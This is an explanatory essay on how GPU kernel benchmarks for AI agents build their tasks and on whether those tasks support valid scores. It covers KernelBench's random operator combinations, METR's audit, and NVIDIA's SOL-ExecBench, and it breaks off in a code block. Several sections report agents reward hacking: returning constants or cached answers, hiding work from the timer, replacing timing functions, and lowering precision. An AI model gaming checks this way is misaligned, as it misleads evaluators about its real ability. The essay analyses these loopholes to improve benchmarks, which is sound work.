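# Benchmark tasks derived from real model forward passes compared with synthetic tasks

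## What a kernel benchmark measures and what makes its score valid

GPU kernel benchmarks measure how well AI systems write fast code for graphics processors (GPUs). A kernel is a small program that runs one computation on a GPU, such as a matrix multiplication. Typically, an AI agent receives correct but slow code and has to return a faster version that computes the same thing. Benchmarks differ in where these tasks come from. Some designers combine basic mathematical steps into exercises, others use automated tools to extract pieces of existing model code, and others start from a real model and break down what it computes when it runs. Oliaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) take the last approach in *FastKernels*. They argue that agents can score well on existing benchmarks with kernels that break, or lose their advantage, in real systems. How much a task's origin matters depends on what a score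 is supposed to show, a problem that researchers in educational testing have studied for much longer than computer scientists have.

*Towards Automated Kernel Generation in the Era of LLMs* (Yu, Zang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, says that kernel quality often matters more for the speed and cost of running AI than the hardware's peak performance. Good kernels can also take years to appear. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) points out that FlashAttention, an efficient kernel for the transformer's central operation, came five years after the transformer, the design behind current language models. An agent that could write good kernels would speed up AI research, which is why METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, tried to measure how well agents do it. METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) describes kernel writing as a concrete bottleneck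 in AI development and says that automated AI research could outpace society's ability to adapt.

Scores on KernelBench, a suite of 250 tasks, have risen fast. When Ouyang and colleagues released it, the best models matched PyTorch, the standard software library for neural networks, on fewer than 20% of the tasks. Yu and colleagues list a later system, CUDA Agent, that ran faster than PyTorch on 99% of the suite's single-operator tasks. This could mean that AI has nearly mastered this part of kernel engineering, or that those tasks were never much like kernel engineering.

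### One layer of a transformer

A transformer language model is a stack of near-identical layers, often several dozen. The input to a layer is a tensor (an array of numbers) with one row for each token, or word fragment, of the text. The layer first rescales each row to a standard size (normalisation). Three matrix multiplications then produce a query, a key and a value from each row. Attention compares each token's query with the keys of that token and the ones before it, turns the results into weights with the softmax function, and uses them to take a weighted sum of the values. The output goes through another matrix multiplication and is added to the layer's original input. The second half of the layer normalises again, runs two or three more matrix multiplications with a simple nonlinear function between them, and ends with another addition.

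Each of these steps is an operator, and a model's forward pass is the full sequence of operators from input to output, through every layer. Programmers group related operators into modules, such as an attention module. Other code creates a module with certain settings and calls it with certain arguments. Those settings and arguments form the module's interface. The GPU runs one or more kernels to execute each operator.

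Running a separate kernel for each operator wastes time moving data to and from the GPU's main memory. For example, Oliaro and colleagues list three steps as a natural candidate for fusion in real models: the addition in the middle of the layer, the normalisation after it, and the conversion of the result to a less precise number format (quantisation). Three separate kernels make seven transfers of a whole array to or from main memory, because the addition reads two arrays and writes one, and each of the other steps reads one and writes one. A fused kernel does the same arithmetic while the numbers stay in fast memory on the chip. It makes four transfers, reading the two inputs and writing the quantised result and the sum, which the layer needs again later.

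The best kernel for a computation also depends on the dimensions of the tensors and their number format, as Ouyang and colleagues note. The same layer might process a 2,000-token prompt as a matrix of 2,000 rows, then process the answer one token at a time, with a single row per user. The operators have the same names in both phases, but a kernel tuned for the first can be a poor choice for the second.

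### From a task to a score

KernelBench uses a common task format. The agent receives a PyTorch file with functions that generate inputs of a fixed shape and a class named `Model`, whose `forward` function defines the correct output. It has to return a class named `ModelNew` with the same behaviour. In the smallest example, from Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench*, the Stanford group's introduction to the suite, `forward` returns `a + b` for two rows of 128 random numbers. The solution replaces the plus sign with a short GPU program in which each thread adds one pair. In larger tasks the agent decides which operators to rewrite or fuse, and how.

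The checker runs both versions on five sets of random inputs and accepts the new one if the outputs agree within a tolerance of 0.01. Then it times them. The speedup is the baseline's running time divided by the submission's, so a 2× speedup means the submission takes half as long. In KernelBench the PyTorch code is both the reference implementation, which defines the right answer, and the baseline, which sets the time to beat. The reference and the baseline can also be different code. Oliaro and colleagues, for example, time submissions against the kernels shipped in production software.

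To combine correctness and speed over a whole suite of N tasks, Ouyang and colleagues defined fast_p, the share of tasks that an agent solves correctly and more than p times faster than the baseline:

$$\text{fast}_p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left(\text{correct}_i \wedge \text{speedup}_i > p\right)$$

With p = 0, this is the share of correct solutions. The other common summary is the geometric mean, the n-th root of the product of n speedups. It suits ratios better than the ordinary average. If one task runs at 2× the baseline speed and another at 0.5×, the geometric mean is 1×, while the ordinary average is 1.25×, a gain of 25%.

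Suppose an agent attempts four tasks from the transformer layer, with these invented timings:

| Task | Baseline | Submission | Correct | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | 0.08 ms | 0.02 ms | yes | 4.0× |
| Activation | 0.30 ms | 0.20 ms | yes | 1.5× |
| Matrix multiplication | 2.00 ms | 4.00 ms | yes | 0.5× |
| Attention | 1.50 ms | 0.15 ms | no | no credit |

Here fast_0 is 75%, fast_1 is 50% and fast_2 is 25%. The geometric mean depends on how incorrect and slow solutions are counted. Oliaro and colleagues average over correct solutions only, which gives the cube root of 4 × 1.5 × 0.5, or 1.44×. METR uses the reference code wherever the agent fails to beat it, so every task counts for at least 1×, and the same results give the fourth root of 4 × 1.5 × 1 × 1, or 1.57×.

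Both summaries weight every task equally, but the tasks don't contribute equally to a real layer's runtime, so neither number measures the effect on the layer. The four baseline kernels take 3.88 ms in total. Using all three correct submissions raises the total to 5.72 ms. Using only the two that are faster than their baselines lowers it to 3.72 ms, a gain of about 4%.

### Reading an ability into a number

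A working checker is nearly enough to support the claim that an agent solved 190 of 250 tasks. The broader claim that the agent can do kernel engineering is about an ability, which psychologists call a construct, and construct validity is the degree to which the score supports that claim. The psychologist Samuel Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity is a property of how people interpret a score, not of the test itself. On this view, the same suite can be good evidence for a narrow claim and almost no evidence for a broad one.

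Messick named two major threats to validity. Construct underrepresentation means that the test leaves out part of the ability. Two of the KernelBench limitations that METR lists are examples. Every task runs on a single GPU, though large systems spread a model over many and must move data between them, and every test uses fixed shapes. The other threat is construct-irrelevant variance, where scores change for reasons unrelated to the ability. It can lower scores, as when a history exam demands unusually good reading, or raise them, as when something in the task gives the answer away. METR found tasks of the second kind in KernelBench, such as one that takes the mean of a softmax. The outputs of a softmax always sum to one, so the mean of n outputs is 1/n whatever the input. An agent that notices this can return a constant and record a huge speedup without optimising anything on the GPU.

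What counts as irrelevant is open to argument. In the reading example, Messick held that reading skill contaminates a measure of knowledge but belongs in a prediction of performance in a job that requires reading. Kernel tasks have the same ambiguity. The awkward interface of a production module is irrelevant if the benchmark is meant to measure skill at numerical code, but relevant if it is meant to measure the ability to deliver kernels that engineers can use. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, make the general point that treating a score as evidence of a capability presupposes a theory of what that capability is.

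Messick also warned that "authentic" simulations of real work are exposed to both threats, partly because a rich context contains clues. He mentions test material that some candidates already know well, such as a familiar reading passage. Tasks from well-known models have a similar problem, since expert kernels for many of them are public and an agent may have seen them in training.

Michael Kane, another theorist of testing, proposed dividing the reasoning from a score to a decision into a chain of inferences, each with its own evidence. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments* (2015), which explains his framework to medical educators, lists four inferences: scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and implications.

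Scoring a kernel suite means turning what the agent submitted into a number. This step is valid if the kernels that pass the check are correct and the timer measured the work they did. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) stresses that a score is no evidence about unchecked properties, which for a kernel might include its memory use or its behaviour at other input shapes. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) observes that several widely used agent benchmarks grade by fixed rules, which leaves open whether those rules capture the intended ability.

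Generalisation means inferring from results on the suite's tasks to results on other tasks of the same kind. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives conditions that together are sufficient for this: the test data are independent of the model, they are independent draws from a single distribution, and there are enough of them. Extrapolation extends the inference to real work, here the speed and correctness of the kernel inside a system that serves users. Implications are the decisions that follow, such as whether to deploy the kernel or to conclude that AI has started to automate AI research.

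Strong evidence for one step can't make up for weak evidence for another. Reynolds (2026) adds in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that well-supported steps may not form a chain. One study might show that an agent's kernels are fast in isolation, and another that faster kernels cut the cost of serving a model. If the second study used kernels written by human experts that already worked inside the serving software, the two studies together don't show that the agent's kernels would cut that cost.

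Language-model benchmarks in general do poorly by these standards. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, while 28.5% used only constructed tasks. All the items came from readily available data in 12.3% of the benchmarks, and 17.1% used any random sampling. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity. These percentages are somewhat uncertain because pairs of reviewers who coded the same papers agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.524).

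*The Price of Intelligence* (2026) builds a price index for AI services on a scale of model capability, and directly applies Kane's steps to audit that scale against criteria registered in advance. The scale failed the scoring step because some benchmarks behaved differently for models released after the benchmarks were published, and generalisation was "not established". Yet capability estimates with and without the six suspect benchmarks put models in almost the same order (a rank correlation of 0.998). The paper concludes that agreement on rankings doesn't justify claims about levels. The same caution applies to kernels, because a suite could rank agents correctly while its speedups bore no relation to actual electricity costs.

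### The argument for tasks from real models

Oliaro and colleagues write of their suite that "No task is synthetic", because every task is an operation that runs in a real model. Spelled out as an argument for better evidence, the idea goes roughly like this:

1. Deployed AI systems run particular operators, at particular shapes and in particular number formats.
2. Tasks traced to those systems sample that work.
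3. Tasks invented by combining operators may not sample it.
4. An agent's performance depends on which operators and shapes it faces.
5. So, other things equal, scores on traced tasks support stronger conclusions about deployment than scores on invented tasks do.

Premise 1 is empirical and hardly in doubt. Premise 2 is also empirical, but it requires more than that an operation occurs in a model, which anyone can check. The operation must also be representative. Bean and colleagues give an example from mathematics. AIME is a real examination that students sit without calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, and success on it wouldn't predict performance on larger numbers. A collection of real operators could be similarly unrepresentative if it gave equal weight to operators that take up very different amounts of running time. Under Freiesleben and Zezulka's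 strict conditions, a script that combines operators at random may even come closer to proper sampling than a hand-picked list of models, though it samples from a population of tasks that its designers made up.

Premise 3 as worded is almost true by logic alone, because nothing in the method of combining operators ties the result to any model. The stronger claim that invented tasks *do not* resemble real work is empirical, and it could be true of some suites and false of others.

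Most of the disagreement should probably be about premise 4. The best kernel changes with operator and shape, but the ranking of agents and the size of their gains may not. If skill at invented tasks carried over fully to real ones, a task's origin would make little practical difference. Reynolds recalls that vendors advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations because of how they had built them, and that a later evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries. The effect of a task's origin also has to be tested, by changing where the tasks come from while holding the inputs, the baseline and the correctness check fixed. Comparing FastKernels with KernelBench can't isolate that effect, because the two suites differ in all of these respects.

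## Tasks made by combining operators

*Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls KernelBench the de facto standard for testing language models on GPU code. Several teams have audited its tasks, so it is a useful example of what goes wrong when designers build tasks from operators. The auditors found tasks whose output never changes, tasks with inefficient reference code and tasks that run too briefly to time accurately. Some of these faults came from combining operators at random. Others came from the choice of test inputs and could just as easily occur in tasks taken from real models.

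### Where the tasks come from

KernelBench's 250 tasks fall into three levels, each with a different origin. Level 1 has 100 tasks with one operator each. Ouyang and colleagues write in their introduction to the suite that they listed operators by hand, wrote representative examples in PyTorch and used language models to generate variants, so a few operators became many tasks. A convolution, for example, slides a small grid of weights across an image or other array. Its variants differ in their number of dimensions, in whether the grid has equal sides, and in whether the operation runs in its normal or transposed form. In the KernelBench paper, Ouyang and colleagues mention 34 convolution variants that DeepSeek-V3 never solved, even with 100 attempts. Convolutions therefore make up at least a third of the level, though a standard transformer layer contains none. Simple tasks like these can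 still help diagnose what a model can't do.

Level 2 has 100 tasks that combine operators at random. The team listed "mainloop" operators, which do the heavy computation (matrix multiplications and convolutions), and "epilogue" operators, which apply a lighter operation to the result, such as an activation function or a normalisation. For each task, a script picked one mainloop operator and two to five epilogue operators. A language model then wrote the PyTorch code from this specification and one worked example.

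Some of the combinations resemble real models. For example, a convolution followed by a bias and a ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero) is standard in image classifiers. But a combination doesn't have to appear in any real model, so these tasks are bottom-up. Each task is named after the operators the script drew. `Conv2d_Mish_Mish` applies the same activation function twice in a row, and `Gemm_Scale_BatchNorm` (a matrix multiplication, a scaling and a normalisation) is both task 33 and task 39.

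Level 3 has 50 whole networks, so KernelBench used real models from the start. According to the introduction, a language model wrote well-known designs such as AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and the team took others, such as MiniGPT, from GitHub. The paper, however, describes both as collected from GitHub. METR notes that the level is mostly "classic" designs from the mid-2010s. At least one task isn't an established model. Ouyang and colleagues describe it as a hypothetical attention mechanism with ReLU in place of softmax. They also offered 20 "aspirational" Level 4 tasks, based on language models from 2019 to 2022, but published no results for them.

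The team chose the input shapes by hand at every level. Even in a Level 3 task, then, only the sequence of operators comes from a real model, and many of those models are ones that few companies would still want to speed up. The paper nonetheless describes all 250 tasks as drawn from modern, real-world workloads and says that success on them "directly maps to production value". Those claims are hard to reconcile with the use of a script that picks operators at random for some tasks.

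Some models did best on the random combinations (Level 2). After ten rounds of feedback, DeepSeek-R1 beat PyTorch on 43% of Level 1, 72% of Level 2 and 18% of Level 3. DeepSeek-V3 did worst on Level 2, with 19%, 6% and 14%, and wrote correct kernels for only 9% of those tasks. One likely reason for R1's high Level 2 score is that PyTorch by default runs each operator as a separate step, so correct code can easily gain speed by fusing the operators in any task with several light ones. The same would apply to many real sequences. Another possible reason is that some of the combinations contain less work than they seem to.

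### Combinations that collapse

A task is degenerate when its output depends on much less of the input than its list of operators suggests. Softmax produces the clearest cases. For a list of n numbers it returns

$$\text{softmax}(x)_i = \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{x_j}}$$

The n outputs of a softmax share a denominator equal to the sum of their numerators, so they add up to 1 and their mean is always 1/n. If n is 1, the output is $e^{x}/e^{x} = 1$. A softmax placed after a mean that leaves a single number therefore always returns 1, regardless of what was computed before it.

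Task 13 of Level 2 runs a three-dimensional transposed convolution, averages over the channels so that one is left, adds a bias, and applies softmax across that single channel. It then applies tanh and multiplies by a constant. The softmax of a single value is always 1, so every entry of the output is tanh(1), about 0.76, times the constant. Lange and colleagues print a kernel that their system found for this task. The code loops through the whole convolution, notes in a comment that the softmax is always 1.0, and writes this fixed value without using the convolution's result. A compiler can delete loops whose results the program never uses, which is probably why the kernel ran 123.6 times faster than PyTorch.

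Other combinations do depend on their inputs but waste most of the work. Task 14 multiplies an input by a weight matrix W, halves the result, sums each row and multiplies by a scaling factor s. For one row x of the input, the output is

$$\frac{s}{2}\sum_{h}\sum_{i} x_i W_{hi} = \frac{s}{2}\sum_{i} x_i \left(\sum_{h} W_{hi}\right)$$

The right-hand side needs no matrix multiplication, because a program can add up the weights first and then multiply x by a single list of numbers. With 1,000 input rows and a 1,000 × 1,000 weight matrix, the left-hand side needs a billion multiplications and the right-hand side about a million. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's kernel for this task fused the four operators, kept the full multiplication and still ran 2.6 times faster than PyTorch. An agent that rearranged the sum could in principle achieve a much larger speedup without writing a better matrix multiplication.

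Redundancy can also be minor. Task 7 applies a ReLU and then a leaky ReLU, which has no effect because it changes only negative numbers and the ReLU has already removed them.

In a different group of tasks the operators are fine and the inputs cause the problem. METR's example is relu(x − 2). By default KernelBench draws its inputs from a standard normal distribution, where 97.7% of values are below 2, so the output is zero 97.7% of the time. A kernel that returned only zeros would still fail, because the checker compares every entry and 2.3% of them are positive. But suppose that a later operator takes the mean. The expected value of relu(x − 2) is

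$$\phi(2) - 2\,(1 - \Phi(2)) \approx 0.0540 - 0.0455 = 0.0085$$

where φ is the density of the normal distribution and Φ the probability of a value below a given point. Averaged over 100,000 entries, the result is within about 0.001 of 0.0085 practically every time. KernelBench's tolerance is 0.01, so a kernel that returned zero would now pass.

Averages over large arrays cause the same problem in ordinary loss functions. The mean squared error between two lists of independent standard normal numbers has an expected value of 2. With a million pairs, the computed value typically differs from 2 by only about 0.003. A kernel that always returned 2 would pass the test, even though it would give the wrong loss for any real model.

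The checker compares only outputs, so it can't distinguish a kernel that computes the answer from one that fills an array with the right constant. A kernel can also cache the answer, computing it once and returning the stored array on later calls. If outputs barely change between inputs, the stored array matches each time, and the timer measures only how long it takes to return it.

Testing on more inputs of the same kind wouldn't help with degenerate tasks, where every input gives the same output. Ouyang and colleagues compared the usual five random inputs with 100 on a sample of 100 generated kernels. The 50 kernels that were right on all five inputs were right on all 100, and the 19 with wrong values were wrong every time. This is good evidence that five inputs catch ordinary mistakes, but it has little bearing on degenerate tasks.

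### Is finding the shortcut a skill?

One objection is that an agent that notices a redundant computation has done something useful. Engineers want to know when their code does unnecessary work, because removing that work usually saves more time than tuning it.

The dispute is easiest to see in a Level 1 task that multiplies a diagonal matrix by an ordinary one. The reference code, `torch.diag(A) @ B`, builds an N × N matrix with the N numbers in A on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, then runs a full matrix multiplication. Multiplying each row of B by the corresponding number in A gives the same result. Ouyang and colleagues present a kernel that does this, 13 times faster than PyTorch, as an interesting example of algorithmic optimisation. Lange and colleagues' system found the same shortcut and reached a 51-fold speedup, but they list the task as contaminated.

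How to judge a shortcut depends largely on whether it is valid for every input. A kernel that returns 2 for a mean squared error passes the check but is wrong, because that answer holds only for the test's random numbers. The objection does not justify it. The diagonal shortcut, the rearranged sum in task 14 and the constant softmax in task 13 are mathematical identities, so kernels that use them are correct, and an agent deserves some credit for finding them.

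The full 51x speedup shouldn't be credited to kernel engineering, though, because it mostly measures how much work the reference code wasted. Changing one line of ordinary PyTorch, with no GPU programming, would capture most of the gain. Rewriting the reference that way before timing would separate the ability to find wasted work from the ability to write fast kernels, since any remaining speedup would have to come from the kernel. Also, in a random suite, the script that generates the tasks determines how often operators cancel each other, so finding many cancellations there doesn't indicate how much waste the agent would find in a real model.

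Real models are partly protected from the worst cases, because a network whose output never depends on its input can't learn anything, and its developers would notice. Image classifiers often contain both a global mean and a softmax, but the mean leaves one value per channel, another layer turns these values into a score for each class, and the softmax runs over many classes. The degenerate tasks use the same operators without this structure. Training doesn't protect against redundant steps, though, because a network learns just as well with them.

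### METR's audit

METR carried out a construction audit, a check of the tasks themselves, before testing its own agent on KernelBench. It removed tasks according to three properties of their outputs:

| Property of the output | Example | Wrong kernel that could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Every value lies between −0.01 and 0.01 | Softmax over a row of 10,000 numbers | Returns zeros |
| Values hardly change with the random seed | Mean squared error over a million pairs | Returns a constant or a stored answer |
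| Values are nearly uniform along an axis | The mean of a softmax, for each row | Computes one entry and copies it |

Softmax alone is an important example because every transformer uses it. Over a row of 10,000 standard normal numbers, the average output is 0.0001, and an input would have to exceed about 5 to produce an output of 0.01. In nearly every row, all the correct outputs therefore differ from zero by less than the tolerance. Lange and colleagues, who later applied similar filters, flagged KernelBench's single-operator softmax task on all four of their numerical criteria. A tolerance that scaled with the size of the outputs might have prevented this problem, but taking the operator from a real model wouldn't have.

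METR's filters removed 45 of the 250 tasks in Levels 1 to 3 of KernelBench. Among the affected tasks, METR found expressions that simplify to a constant, activation functions applied outside their useful range, and losses and means that settle to one value as the input grows. It repaired some of the losses and means by randomising the variance of the inputs. Some recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step and carry a hidden state between steps, also kept their state between calls, so their output depended on earlier calls as well as on the input. METR changed these networks to take the state as an input.

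METR also thought that better starting weights or test inputs could have repaired many of the tasks it removed. If so, the random combinations were less of a problem than the count of 45 suggests. But the filters checked only outputs, not whether the reference code was wasteful. The output of the diagonal multiplication varies normally, and the task is sound by Lange and colleagues' numerical criteria. METR expected that some of the remaining tasks were still flawed.

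To make the suite more current, METR added 14 tasks from recent models and called them Level 5. Five come from the language model DeepSeek-V3, two from Meta's Llama language models, three from the video generator Hunyuan Video and one from the image generator Stable Diffusion 3. The other three are state space models (S4, RWKV and Mamba2), which process long sequences without standard attention. METR left out many models because their architecture is identical to Llama's. Some tasks cover the same component under different conditions, such as small and large batches for DeepSeek-V3's mixture-of-experts layer, which sends each token to a few of many sub-networks.

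METR based these tasks on real models, but scaled each architecture down to fit on one GPU and wrote fairly naive starting code. In one published solution to a DeepSeek-V3 task, the model has ten layers and processes two sequences of 128 tokens, a tiny workload for such a model. The difficulty of the new tasks varied between models. GPT-4o nearly caught up with the stronger o3-mini on Level 5 after METR fine-tuned it on 1,200 good solutions from Levels 1 to 3, but the best results on the DeepSeek tasks stayed much lower than on the rest of the level. METR warns that the sample is small, but the fine-tuning result is rare evidence that training on KernelBench's older and partly synthetic tasks can carry over to recent architectures.

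### Repairing the suite

In July 2025, Ouyang and colleagues released a repaired version of the public dataset. Stanford Scaling Intelligence's *KernelBench v0.1*, which announced the changes, states that a task should be replaced only if it is "fundamentally unfixable", a more conservative rule than METR's. The team kept some tasks that METR had flagged for drastic reductions or redundant operations, reasoning that these occur in standard uses such as classification or bring out difficult edge cases. The announcement also says that METR removed 43 tasks, while METR's own account says 45, and doesn't explain the difference.

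Only two Level 1 tasks needed replacement, a product reduction and a cosine-similarity loss. The team repaired other losses, including some that scaled their inputs by such small numbers that the output was nearly zero. At Level 2, the team found the softmax after a global mean, transposed convolutions that enlarged an array just before pooling shrank it again, and normalisations whose second pass had no effect. It reordered the operators and restored missing linear layers. At Level 3, it gave recurrent networks their hidden state as an explicit input, as METR had done.

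These repairs show that a designer can keep a bottom-up task and remove its degeneracy. Once people have rearranged the operators into an order that makes sense, the suite no longer samples tasks at random, and its tasks are probably closer to what a real network would contain.

The largest changes were to the size of the inputs. Starting a kernel takes a GPU a small, roughly fixed amount of time, known as launch overhead. On an H100, a high-end Nvidia GPU, dozens of Level 1 and 2 tasks finished so quickly that this overhead could make up most of the measured time. The ReLU task took 13 microseconds. If 5 of those were overhead, a kernel that did the remaining work twice as fast would take 9 microseconds, a speedup of 1.44 instead of 2. Overhead can also exaggerate a speedup, because fusing several tiny kernels into one reduces the number of launches and can look like a large gain even if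 the arithmetic is no better.

Stanford Scaling Intelligence resized the tasks to run for 1 to 15 ms, long enough that a fixed overhead of a few microseconds hardly matters. ReLU's running time rose from 0.013 ms to 6.97 ms, a sum reduction's from 0.0148 ms to 5.41 ms, and a square matrix multiplication's from 0.347 ms to 3.81 ms.

The resized tasks are less realistic. An H100 can move about 3.35 terabytes per second to and from its main memory, so in the 6.97 ms the ReLU task takes, it could move about 23 gigabytes. Even at half that rate, the task must process an array of several gigabytes. A transformer layer that applied an activation function to 2,000 tokens, with 16,384 two-byte numbers for each, would handle about 66 megabytes. Many kernels in real systems are short, and their launch overhead matters to whoever runs them. The resized tasks measure more cleanly how well a kernel uses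 the GPU on large arrays, but that isn't always what limits a deployed model.

The announcement also proposes a check against physical limits. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices in a two-byte format takes about 137 billion arithmetic operations. An H100 can do at most about 990 trillion a second, so the multiplication should take at least 0.138 ms, and a shorter measured time suggests an error. The check would catch many cached and constant answers, but it assumes that the task needs all the operations in its reference code. If one of the matrices were diagonal, a correct kernel would only have to read the other matrix and write the result, about 67 megabytes in total. At full memory bandwidth that takes 0.020 ms, so it could run almost seven times faster than the supposed limit without cheating.

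Some of the cheating the announcement describes is unrelated to how the tasks were built. Models have submitted kernels that do no work and pass because the checker reads the kernel's output from memory that still holds the reference's answer. METR removed one result that it attributed to this. Other kernels have run their work on one GPU queue while the timer measured another. A suite taken entirely from real models would have the same loopholes if it used the same checker and timer.

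### How much of a high score was real?

Lange and colleagues tried to measure how flawed tasks affect scores. They ran their own system on all 200 tasks in the original Levels 1 and 2 of KernelBench. The system prompts several language models to write kernels, tests the kernels on a GPU and uses the best ones as examples in the next round. The average speedup was 3.13×, but it fell to 1.49× when the team excluded contaminated tasks. They conclude that loopholes in the benchmark produced most of the apparent gain.

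The size of the fall depends heavily on the definition of contamination. Four of the team's five criteria are numerical and resemble METR's. For the fifth, the team asked a language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whether the reference code was inefficient or did redundant work. The team flagged 19 tasks from Level 1 and 69 from Level 2, or 88 of the 200, roughly twice as many as METR removed from a larger set. About 60 of the 88 fail only the language model's test.

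That test removed some legitimate tasks. One is the GELU activation function as written in minGPT, a compact open-source implementation of GPT. The code implements the formula as separate multiplications, additions and a tanh, which PyTorch runs one after another by default. In the original KernelBench experiments, DeepSeek-V3 fused them into a single kernel that ran 2.9 times faster. The reference is inefficient, but it comes from real model code, and KernelBench was meant to test the ability to fuse such sequences. The removed tasks also include RMSNorm, the normalisation in Llama models, and Lange and colleagues included a Llama RMSNorm task in their own suite.

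Excluding tasks with slow references also lowers the average by removing the tasks where large speedups are possible. The fall from 3.13× to 1.49× therefore reflects the loss of both fake and real gains, and 1.49× probably underestimates the system's real speedup. The original 3.13× is clearly too high. If it is an ordinary average, the kernels for task 13 and the diagonal multiplication, with speedups of 123.6× and 51.2×, add about 0.86 to it. The same two kernels would raise a geometric mean over 200 tasks by only 4.5%, so a few degenerate tasks distort the results much less in suites that report a geometric mean.

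Lange and colleagues' replacement suite, robust-kbench, takes its tasks from recognisable networks: a small handwritten-digit classifier, the image model ResNet-18 and Llama. It tests kernels with several sets of starting weights and several input shapes, and for some operators it includes the backward pass, the computation that training uses to adjust a model's weights. On these tasks, the team's system sped up the forward pass by up to 2.5× and the backward pass by less.

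The team then timed some of the kernels at input shapes that the system hadn't used during optimisation. Kernels for a ResNet block kept their speed advantage, but kernels for LayerNorm, a normalisation that many transformers use, and for a linear layer followed by ReLU slowed down. Both operations are common in real networks. The system had tuned its kernels to a single shape, so timing them only at that shape would not have revealed the slowdown.

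## Subgraphs cut from model code by a language model

Lange and colleagues took their replacement tasks from three familiar networks, which avoids random combinations but covers few of the operations that companies now run. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), from a team at the chip maker NVIDIA, covers far more. The team had a language model read the code of 124 AI models and cut out pieces to use as tasks, which produced a suite of 235 public problems. Most of the problems are subgraphs, connected pieces of a model's network of operators that can run on their own. Oliaro and colleagues group these with KernelBench's random combinations, as tasks unlike their own. Whether that grouping is fair depends on how much of each task the language model copied from the original code rather than decided itself.

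### NVIDIA's reasons

Lin and colleagues wanted a benchmark that draws its problems from current and emerging models, rewards the use of new hardware, and covers training as well as inference (running a finished model). They note that KernelBench solutions can beat PyTorch without using any recent GPU feature. Their suite targets NVIDIA's B200 and scores each kernel partly by how close its runtime comes to the shortest the hardware allows.

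SOL-ExecBench covers training, which probably made a language model hard to avoid. Companies keep adjusting a model after its main training run, and every adjustment needs a backward pass. Model code usually contains only the forward pass because PyTorch works out the backward pass automatically, so someone has to write out the backward computation. The language model did this for SOL-ExecBench, where 46 of the 235 problems are backward passes. Oliaro and colleagues cover only inference.

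The suite reserves 33 problems for the new number formats: FP8, which stores a number in 8 bits, and NVFP4, which uses 4 bits and a shared scaling factor for every 16 numbers. *CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that for most fused or low-precision shapes on this generation of GPUs, no library kernel yet uses the fastest hardware paths. An agent therefore has no such kernel to copy for those shapes.

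Qu and colleagues' system, built at Amazon, now has correct kernels for all 235 problems. Its average speedup over NVIDIA's baseline is 9.19× on the low-precision problems, 4.04× on single operations and 3.62× on fused ones. The missing library kernels may explain the difference, but NVIDIA's baselines also use only PyTorch and standard Python packages, which could leave more room for improvement in the newest formats. The new matrix instructions appear in the source code of about 77% of the system's kernels, which doesn't prove that they run but suggests that the problems push agents towards new hardware features.

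### From 124 models to 235 problems

Lin and colleagues first collected each model's source code and constants, such as the number of attention heads. They then used a language model to select the important subgraphs and rewrite each one as a standalone PyTorch program with the constants filled in. The language model processed the forward passes one at a time, so that it could skip duplicates, and the backward passes in parallel. For models with low-precision arithmetic, special prompts directed it to the right operations. This produced 7,400 subgraphs, about 60 per model.

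To choose among the subgraphs, the team described each by 11 attributes, including its type of operation, number format, balance of arithmetic and memory traffic, and direction (forward or backward). They used stratified sampling, drawing from each group in the pool so that rare kinds also appear. They also set a target ratio of single-kernel to fused problems and reserved places for low-precision problems. A language model then converted each selected subgraph into a full problem, typically with 16 sets of input dimensions.

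After validation, 245 problems remained. NVIDIA released 235 and kept 10 for a competition. Of the public problems, 26 come from *FlashInfer-Bench*, an earlier suite whose designers recorded real workloads in the software that serves language models to users, so the language model set the boundaries of at most 209 public problems.

### What the validation could catch

Human experts and language models reviewed the problems over several rounds, checking that each was well-formed, captured the intended subgraph and had a correct reference implementation. The team also ran the code on every set of inputs and based the tolerances on how much the reference's results varied between runs.

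NVIDIA took the unusual step of running an optimising agent on every candidate problem. METR's filters looked for known symptoms, such as outputs that never change, but an agent rewarded for speed can also find loopholes that nobody thought to list. In some problems, the agent gained speed by exploiting an ambiguity in the specification instead of writing a faster kernel, and NVIDIA removed those problems. A stronger agent might still find loopholes that this one missed.

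The validation is weaker at catching errors the language model could have made when it rewrote the code. If it had dropped a step or misread a setting, the faulty reference would still have given consistent outputs on every run. Lin and colleagues describe no comparison with the original model's outputs, and apparently left the reviewers to catch such errors.

During the team's optimisation runs, the checks flagged and rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5%, for reward hacking (raising the score without doing the work):

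| Exploit | Submissions | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Computing at lower precision than the problem specifies | 259 | 6.4% |
| Replacing the functions that measure time | 134 | 3.3% |
| Hiding work on a GPU queue that the timer ignores | 100 | 2.5% |
| Returning a stored answer | 67 | 1.6% |

A few rarer exploits make up the rest. Nearly all of these target the checker or the timer, not the tasks themselves. The 14.5% is good evidence that taking tasks from real models doesn't stop agents from cheating, but it has little bearing on whether the language model cut the subgraphs well. It covers only detected cheating by NVIDIA's own agents, so it isn't a general cheating rate. Whether the largest category counts as cheating is also debatable, because engineers often lower precision on purpose. Lin and colleagues allow it when the result stays within tight tolerances and the input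 and output formats match.

Some kernels that pass the official tests fail on other inputs. Qu and colleagues' system found a kernel with a 5.73× speedup for a backward pass through an image model's attention block. The kernel was correct on every official input but failed on some other shapes, because its rounding error grew with the length of the sums. The repaired version's speedup was only 4.17×, although later versions built on it reached 15.20×.

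### Why the position of the cut matters

The three steps from the earlier example of fusion form this small graph:

```
attention result --+
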